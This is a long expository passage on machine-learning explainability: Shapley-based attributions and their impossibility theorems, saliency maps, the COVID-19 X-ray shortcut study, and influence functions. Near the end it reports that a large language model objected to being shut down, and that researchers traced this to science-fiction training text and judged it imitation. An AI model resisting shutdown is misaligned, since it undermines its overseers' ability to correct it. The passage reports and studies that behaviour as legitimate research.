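A set of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with *x* on those features gets the same output as *x*. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the output when the other features stay fixed. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. For the tree at (1, 1), the set containing only feature 1 is the only abductive explanation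 and the only contrastive one. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

The corrected score keeps the Shapley formula but sets *v*(*S*) to 1 if *S* is sufficient and to 0 if it isn't. On the tree, *v* is 0 for the empty set and for feature 2 alone, and 1 for feature 1 alone and for both together. Feature 1 adds 1 to *v* whether it is added first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

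But the corrected score can also miss how much each feature affects the output. In the bank's four-weight loan formula, changing any feature changes the total, so only all four features together are sufficient for the exact total. The corrected score then gives each feature 1/4, even though a missed payment lowers the total by far more points than a unit of debt does. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ. This helps, but the scores then depend on δ, much as SHAP values depend on the baseline.

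Sufficiency is also hard to check in a complex model. The tool nuSHAP can instead check it on only a sample of inputs, but a set of features may then pass because the sample contains no counterexample. nuSHAP estimates the Shapley values from random feature orders because no fast exact method is known.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 test cases for each tabular dataset and 20 for a dataset of handwritten digits. Agreement among the top five features, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.70 on another small dataset and 0.0 on the digits. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the two small datasets. Low agreement also counts against SHAP only if sufficiency is the right standard.

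A defender of SHAP could answer that the zero is correct for what SHAP measures. Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP values as explaining how to get from the average prediction to the current one. On this tree, that means getting from 3/4 to 1, and feature 1 contributes nothing to that difference when averaged over the two orders. The zero becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that changing feature 1 would make no difference, since changing it from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2.

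### Why attributions may not reveal what happens nearby

People do interpret SHAP values this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. The paper proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably support conclusions about what a model would do if a feature changed. This result doesn't depend on carefully balanced outputs like those of the tree.

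The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = *b*(*x*) − E[ *b*(*X*) ]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.

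Suppose a bank's model uses only income and an applicant earns 2,400. Half of the baseline customers earn 1,000 and score 400, and half earn 4,000 and score 500, so the average score is 450. The applicant scores 480, so by completeness the attribution of income is 30. The score might rise steadily with income, or it might reach 500 at an income of 2,000, fall to 460 at 2,800 and then rise again. The attribution is 30 in both cases, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

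The attribution of income can also change when the model's output for people who earn about 2,400 stays the same. If the model gave the high earners 600 instead of 500, the average would rise to 500 and the attribution of income would fall to −20. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because income must receive the same attribution when the model has other inputs but ignores them.

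The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do show the effect of a change.

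Now suppose a user has to decide from the attributions whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the probability of answering "rises" in the worst case among models whose output rises, and sensitivity the probability of answering "falls" in the worst case among models whose output falls. For any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting its attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

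specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity of 1/2 and a sensitivity of 1/2, so it already reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as an output that changes with the feature and one that stays constant.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might produce models for which attributions work better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because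 they measure the model's behaviour near the input. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. Two queries are enough for the tree. Changing feature 1 moves the output from 1 to 3/2, and changing feature 2 leaves it at 1.

For a numerical feature, the user can try random values near the original and see whether the output moves. If the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* queries can detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability

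1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

and without false alarms. If *L* is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that detecting an effect of the same size with a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The user also has to decide in advance which change matters, whereas people often turn to SHAP because they don't yet know what to ask.

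### Correlated features and retrained models

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a single trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), deals with what happens when a developer retrains the model. Suppose a lender's data includes income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce similarly accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio.

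Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every trained model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem uses "completeness" in a different sense. The proof is short. A complete ranking must put either income or the ratio first, and a stable one must keep that order for both models. But the models' attributions rank the two features in opposite orders, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

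The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that retraining can reverse the order, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report a tie where no clear difference remains. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which features carry information in general. But a refused applicant needs an explanation of the one model that scored her, and a ranking can be faithful to that model even if retraining would change it.

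### When methods disagree

Users who try several attribution methods often get conflicting answers. According to Sarpong and Commey, a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods make different assumptions about absent features, baselines and neighbourhoods. The tree partly supports this view, since SHAP and the corrected score rank its two features in opposite orders even though both are calculated correctly. But some disagreements are errors, such as when two runs of LIME give different explanations only because they used different random samples.

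*Feature Attribution from First Principles* by Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) helps explain when attribution methods are likely to agree on a smooth model. It considers methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features the model ignores, and do not change sharply when the model changes slightly. If two such methods use the same baseline and the model is nearly linear, their attributions must be close, because each is approximately the slope of the output for that feature multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. Larger disagreements require curvature or interactions between features, which are also common reasons for using a black-box model.

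Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and drop completeness. They start with attributions for simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models from these functions. One version gives each feature the average output when that feature alone keeps its value. On the tree, this would give 1 to feature 1 and 5/4 to feature 2, so feature 1, which determines the output, would still rank second. Dropping an axiom therefore doesn't solve the problem if the method still compares averages.

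Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the other choices behind them. A reader could then tell whether two SHAP analyses used the same average. Reporting these choices protects less against deliberate deception, because attributions can change greatly while predictions stay almost the same, and someone can make a biased model produce explanations that look harmless.

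## Heat maps and the chest X-ray model that used the wrong evidence

An image classifier's features are pixels, so an attribution for one photograph can contain tens of thousands of numbers. That is too many to read as a list, but software can draw them as colours over the picture to make a heat map, also called a saliency map.

### Gradients and flat regions

The simplest heat map shows the gradient. For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the score for a class would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixel by the size of that number.

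The gradient only describes how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose a score depends on the brightness *x* of a single pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score is 2*x* up to a brightness of 0.5 and stays at 1 above that. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.8, making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. Its gradient is 0, so the heat map leaves it blank, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the pixel were black.

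Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline image *x̄* to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*b*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the pixel in the example brightens from 0 to 0.8. The slope is 2 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline.

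With a grey baseline of 0.6, the slope is 0 all the way, so the attribution is 0. With a black baseline, black pixels always get 0. LIME has the same problem when it switches patches off by making them black. Expected Gradients, an extension of the method, averages over many baseline images so the result doesn't depend on a single arbitrary one. Neither version necessarily shows what a small change to a pixel would do, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers this kind of attribution.

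### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of the class score *S* for every cell of every feature map *A*ᵏ, and then averages over the *Z* cells of each map to get one weight per map:

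αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Here is an invented example with two feature maps of four cells each, weighted 0.5 and −0.5.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
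| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heat map marks only the top left. It gives zero both to the bottom left, where neither filter found anything, and to the two cells on the right, where the evidence counted against the class. The grid is also coarse. In a typical network it might be seven by seven, so a small letter in the corner of an X-ray would fill only part of one cell.

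Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. It calculates the gradient as usual, but sets negative values to zero as they pass backwards through each unit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of the image.

### COVID-19 detectors at other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

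Their Dataset I replicated the usual design. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites. The two sources therefore differed in many ways besides the disease, and any consistent difference between them would predict the label. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. He explained in a news article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

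Dataset II, which was meant to be better, combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

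| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the network's predictive performance. The drop is about 47% of the network's performance above random guessing.

The researchers had not expected such a large drop for Dataset II, but their summary of the data suggests one reason. The X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive images, compared with 4.7% of the negative images. A rule that called every front-to-back image positive would have an AUC of about 0.77 on this dataset without using any information about the lungs.

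The researchers tested other explanations for the drop in performance at other hospitals, since a drop alone doesn't prove that a network relies on spurious features. Simpler networks did not close the gap. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since X-rays in scientific papers are more likely to show signs of COVID-19 than X-rays of everyone with a positive laboratory test. So the researchers also trained networks on Dataset II, counting the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. These networks had an AUC of 0.74 on Dataset I, only slightly above the original 0.70.

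### What the networks used

DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps with Expected Gradients, using negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. But many highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The map for one positive image highlighted only the diaphragm.

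The second method used images generated by a CycleGAN. Two of its networks, *G* and *F*, translate images between two sets, in this case negative and positive X-rays, and the other two are trained to distinguish the translations from real images. Translating an image *x* with *G* and then back with *F* should return the original, so training also penalises the difference between *F*(*G*(*x*)) and *x*. This keeps the changes small, and comparing an image with its translation shows what distinguishes the two sets.

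The translations made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The CycleGAN learned from the images and not from the classifiers, so its translations alone could only show which differences a classifier could use. The researchers therefore gave the translated images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They concluded that the translations had altered most of the features that the classifiers used, but the result only shows that the altered features were enough to change the prediction.

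The best evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. In one test, the researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. The classifier outputs log odds, which are converted here to probabilities.

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | About 1 in a million | About 50% |
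| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and the reported p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score more. The heat maps also led to the shoulder test. Shoulders tended to reach the upper border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones, because the patients were positioned differently.

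DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They cite the drop in AUC and the possibility that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the beam did so almost perfectly on both datasets, so a classifier could use either one wherever it is related to the disease. The exact share is uncertain because the edits show that certain shortcuts mattered in certain images, but not how much of the AUC came from shortcuts.

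The heat maps helped the researchers decide what to edit. According to the Allen School, they already suspected shortcuts because so little training data existed for such a new disease. Averaging all the images in each collection also revealed differences in the markers and borders.

### Radiologists' outlines and deleted pixels

Another way to judge a heat map is to compare it with the area a radiologist has outlined as diseased. The usual measure is the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either. DeGrave and colleagues discuss a 2020 study in which heat maps for medical classifiers did not mark the relevant disease. They point out that the heat maps may have misrepresented the classifiers, or the classifiers may not have relied on the diseased areas. A map that marked only the letter "L" would have no overlap with the radiologist's outline, but it might be quite accurate for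 some of the COVID-19 predictions. A large overlap is also ambiguous, because it shows that the map is plausible but not that it is faithful to the classifier.

Deletion and insertion scores test whether a heat map identifies the pixels that matter to the model. For the deletion score, the software removes pixels over many steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score after each step. If the map is right about which pixels matter, the class score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a large area.

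Suppose an image has four patches, and removing them in the order given by the heat map lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the score is plotted against the fraction of the image removed, the area under the curve is 0.35. If adding the patches to a blank image in the same order changes the score from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the area under the corresponding insertion curve is 0.625.

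DeGrave and colleagues ran one step of a deletion test on 100 images that their network had classified as negative. They swapped the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions for the corresponding pixels of an average COVID-19-positive image. Their plots show that this raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than replacing random pixels did, although one sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. The attributions were therefore better than chance at finding pixels that affected the output, but this is a low standard and does not show that every marked region mattered.

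Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. An X-ray with thousands of scattered pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may change because the image looks damaged and not because evidence is missing. The result may also depend on what replaces the pixels. Black patches near the border might resemble one hospital's framing, and a grey patch in the shape of an "L" would still show that an "L" had been there. An edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and uses no model, might do well on the test just because removing the edges ruins the picture.

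One response, known as ROAR, also removes the pixels from all the training images and retrains the network, so that the altered test images resemble those it was trained on. But the retrained network may rely on different features. The test therefore measures how much information the pixels carry about the label, and no longer directly tests the explanation of the original network.

### Scrambling the weights

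In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that alters the model while keeping the image the same. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomised the layer closest to the output first and worked back until no trained weights were left, comparing the heat map at each stage with the original. They tested several networks, including Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages.

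Randomizing parts of the network changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, so their sharp pictures could not help anyone find a fault in the model.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible many stages later. The outline persists because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If a handwritten digit lies on a black background and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets 0, and the shape of the digit appears regardless of what the network has learned.

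Expected Gradients, the method used in the COVID-19 study, contains the same multiplication. A white laterality marker differs strongly from most baseline images at the same position, so it can stand out in the heat map even when the gradient there is modest. The heat maps alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the networks used the markers, and the swaps were needed to confirm it.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images really relate to labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit also remained visible with Integrated Gradients.

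The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. Such a map can look convincing because people also expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

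### Objections to the test

A method can pass the test without being faithful. For example, a method that drew a map from new random numbers each time would pass because its map would always change, but the map wouldn't explain the model. Adebayo and colleagues present the test only as a way to rule methods out.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's is a reliable test of a saliency method. If every picture contains one object on a plain background, both networks may produce maps of the object because there is nothing else to mark. The experiments therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and were clearly different from those of a random network.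 Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did, so its original failure depended partly on the images. The original result still holds for the original images, on which guided backpropagation gave the same map for a trained network and a random one.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on more methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified reacted to random weights. This fits the 2018 result, because guided backpropagation modifies the gradients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image model designed to show how much each patch contributes. HiT's maps varied greatly once all the blocks were random. When only the final classification layer was random, the correlation between pixel rankings fell more steeply than the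 correlation between pixel values, so how sensitive a method appears can depend on how similarity is measured.

### Faults that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew roughly what to look for. In a 2022 study of unknown spurious features, Adebayo and colleagues also tested heat maps without human participants. In one task, networks estimated the age group of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image from the pre-puberty group. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to an image from another group changed the prediction to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time. To count as normal, a network had to keep the rate of such changes below 10% for every planted feature.

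They compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they considered scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate.

| Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
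| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also mark it to a considerable extent when the network does not use it (second row). Readers therefore cannot safely conclude that a highlighted tag affected the prediction.

The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault to this user. Three of the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks, but a user with one network has no second map to compare. The results were worse for a blurred background, which the maps showed poorly even when the researchers knew it was there.

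In the study's user experiment, warning participants about possible spurious features helped little. Warned participants still gave the faulty classifier a median recommendation of 3 out of 5 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, compared with 4 when they saw no explanation. Only TCAV led warned participants to reject the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, so the user must already suspect that concept.

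*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* criticises the similarity scores. On a simple task with an artificial stripe, the paper constructed ideal heat maps, which marked the stripe whenever the network used it, and heat maps of pure noise. In the comparison meant to represent an unsuspecting user, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. The similarity scores are therefore poor evidence that explanations fail, because they couldn't separate perfect explanations from noise.

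The paper's alternative is to train a second classifier to tell from a heat map whether the network behind it is faulty. This classifier was trained on maps from 70 faulty and 70 normal networks and tested on maps from 60 other networks. It was right 80% of the time when the planted feature was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On images that belonged to the affected class but did not contain the planted feature, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

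The heat maps therefore contained information about the fault that people often could not see. The second classifier, however, had learned from examples of networks with that fault, and anyone who can supply such examples already suspects it. The result suggests that better tools could extract more information from heat maps, but it does not show how to find a fault that nobody has thought of.

Checking the data before training avoids some of these difficulties. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.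 A detector trained on sharpness and contrast would not detect a laterality marker, however. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers a free tool that summarises large collections and selects images for people to check.

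## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that led a model to a particular prediction. Checking a dataset can reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't show which examples those are. Training-data attribution ranks examples by how much the prediction would change if the model were trained without them, whereas feature attribution divides the prediction among parts of the input.

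The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. An analyst removes one example, retrains the model and records the change in the prediction, then puts the example back and repeats the process with the next one. With 1,800 training photographs, this takes 1,800 training runs. A large language model can take weeks to train on many millions of passages, so retraining it once for each passage is infeasible.

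### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced them to deep learning. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss *L* is a penalty for wrong predictions. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Removing an example *z* upsets this balance, and the influence function estimates how far the parameters must move to restore it. If *f* is the output of interest and there are *n* examples, then

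change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

The training gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), measures how fast the loss on the removed example changes with each parameter. It is small for an example that the model fits well. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the parameters move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because moving that way barely changes the average loss on the other examples. The test gradient, ∇*f*, converts the parameter movement into a change in the prediction.

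Suppose a model predicts a bicycle courier's delivery times at θ minutes per kilometre and is trained on three invented deliveries: A (1 km in 5 minutes), B (2 km in 6 minutes) and C (3 km in 13 minutes). With half the squared error as the loss, the best value is θ = 56/14 = 4, so the model predicts 40 minutes for a 10 km delivery.

For C, the model predicts 12 minutes, which is one minute too few. The training gradient is minus the error times the distance, or −3. The Hessian is the average squared distance, 14/3. The test gradient is 10, because each extra minute per kilometre adds 10 minutes to the prediction. The estimated effect of removing C is therefore

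1/3 × 10 × 3/14 × (−3) ≈ −2.1 minutes

Retraining on A and B alone gives θ = 17/5 = 3.4 and a prediction of 34 minutes, which is a change of −6.

| Delivery removed | Estimated change (minutes) | Change after retraining (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| B | +2.9 | +4.0 |
| C | −2.1 | −6.0 |

The signs are right, but the estimate ranks B first and retraining ranks C first. The formula uses the curvature from all three deliveries, even though removing C removes 9/14 of it.

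This error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the courier had 100 copies of each delivery, removing one copy of C would lower the prediction by 0.0214 minutes according to the formula and by 0.0216 after retraining. Removing all 100 copies would still lower it by 6 minutes, but the 100 separate estimates add up to only 2.1. Many similar examples can therefore have a large combined effect even if each has a tiny score.

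### Dogs, fish and four children

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining, and the two matched closely for a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. They retrained this network from its existing parameters rather than from a new random start, a choice that later became important.

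They then compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was the Inception v3 network with only its top layer retrained, and the other was a support vector machine that classified photographs by how similar their pixel values were. Both correctly classified the same test photograph as a fish. For the support vector machine, training photographs had less influence the more their pixels differed from the test photograph's, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly hurt it. For Inception, some of the most helpful training photographs were of dogs, which shows that an example can influence a prediction without looking relevant to it.

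The estimates also helped find a planted fault. The researchers trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They had removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking children. But for one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. An analyst could have noticed this without suspecting age in advance, although a real fault may involve far more than four examples.

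### Retraining as a disputed standard

Results were worse for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained small networks to classify iris flowers and compared influence functions' ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. These networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so the errors can't have come from a poor approximation of its inverse. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even retraining gave noisy results.

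The courier's model has only one best value of θ, but retraining a deep network from a new random start can give a different model even on the same examples. If an example is also removed, the change in a prediction combines the effect of removing it with the effect of the new start.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and one from approximating the inverse Hessian. The other three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the trained parameters, includes a damping term that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and leaves out the effect of training an unfinished network for longer. These three parts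 made up most of the gap, and in most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues call the quantity that the formula does approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of *z*, it gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/*n*) × *L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

θ₀ stands for the trained parameters. The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training data, as measured by *D*. The second cancels the influence of *z*, and the third is the damping term.

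This is a good defence of the formula for a developer looking for mislabelled examples, who only needs to know which examples the present network is sensitive to. It is less helpful to a loan applicant who asks whether the bank would have refused her if a certain record had not been in the data, because her question is about retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined the measures used to validate the estimates.

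### Language models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) applied the method to four language models at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Previously, it had been applied to models with at most 300 million. For *f*, they used the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt.

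The Hessian of the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The researchers replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace a trillion entries. The two matrices give the main directions of curvature, and EK-FAC then measures how much curvature there is along each. The researchers do this calculation once per model, and each new query then takes little computation.

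The other obstacle was calculating the training gradients. Doing this for the whole training text would take as much computation as training the model, and the researchers would have to repeat it for each query. They therefore compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, and compared all of them with each training passage in a single pass over at least 10 million passages. They also tried selecting 10,000 passages per query by the words they shared with it, but this misses passages that are related to the query only in meaning.

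The influential passages changed as the models grew.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | Political news with the phrase "continue existing" | Science fiction about a lonely computer, and a story about a man close to death in a desert |
| A sum about selling clips | A legal text about clips in a lift accident | Worked mathematics problems |
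| A search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

In the smallest model, English passages also had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two queries, but their influence grew with model size. For simple facts, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. These examples are illustrations, not a random sample. The search algorithm, for example, ranked third among the passages that remained after filtering. The filter removed passages whose influence came from only a few words, and the researchers did not know whether those were errors.

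No single passage accounted for an ordinary answer. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means one more copy of the passage would make the answer about 11% more probable. When the query was a famous quotation, the top passages contained the quotation, so the method can detect clear cases of copying. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model's objection to being shut down probably came from imitating such stories, not from planning. They called this weak evidence, because if a model learned an ability from many examples, each one might have a low score, as with the 100 copies of delivery C.

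Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. They invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Reworded versions helped if the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and deleting the rest of the sentence didn't change it further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

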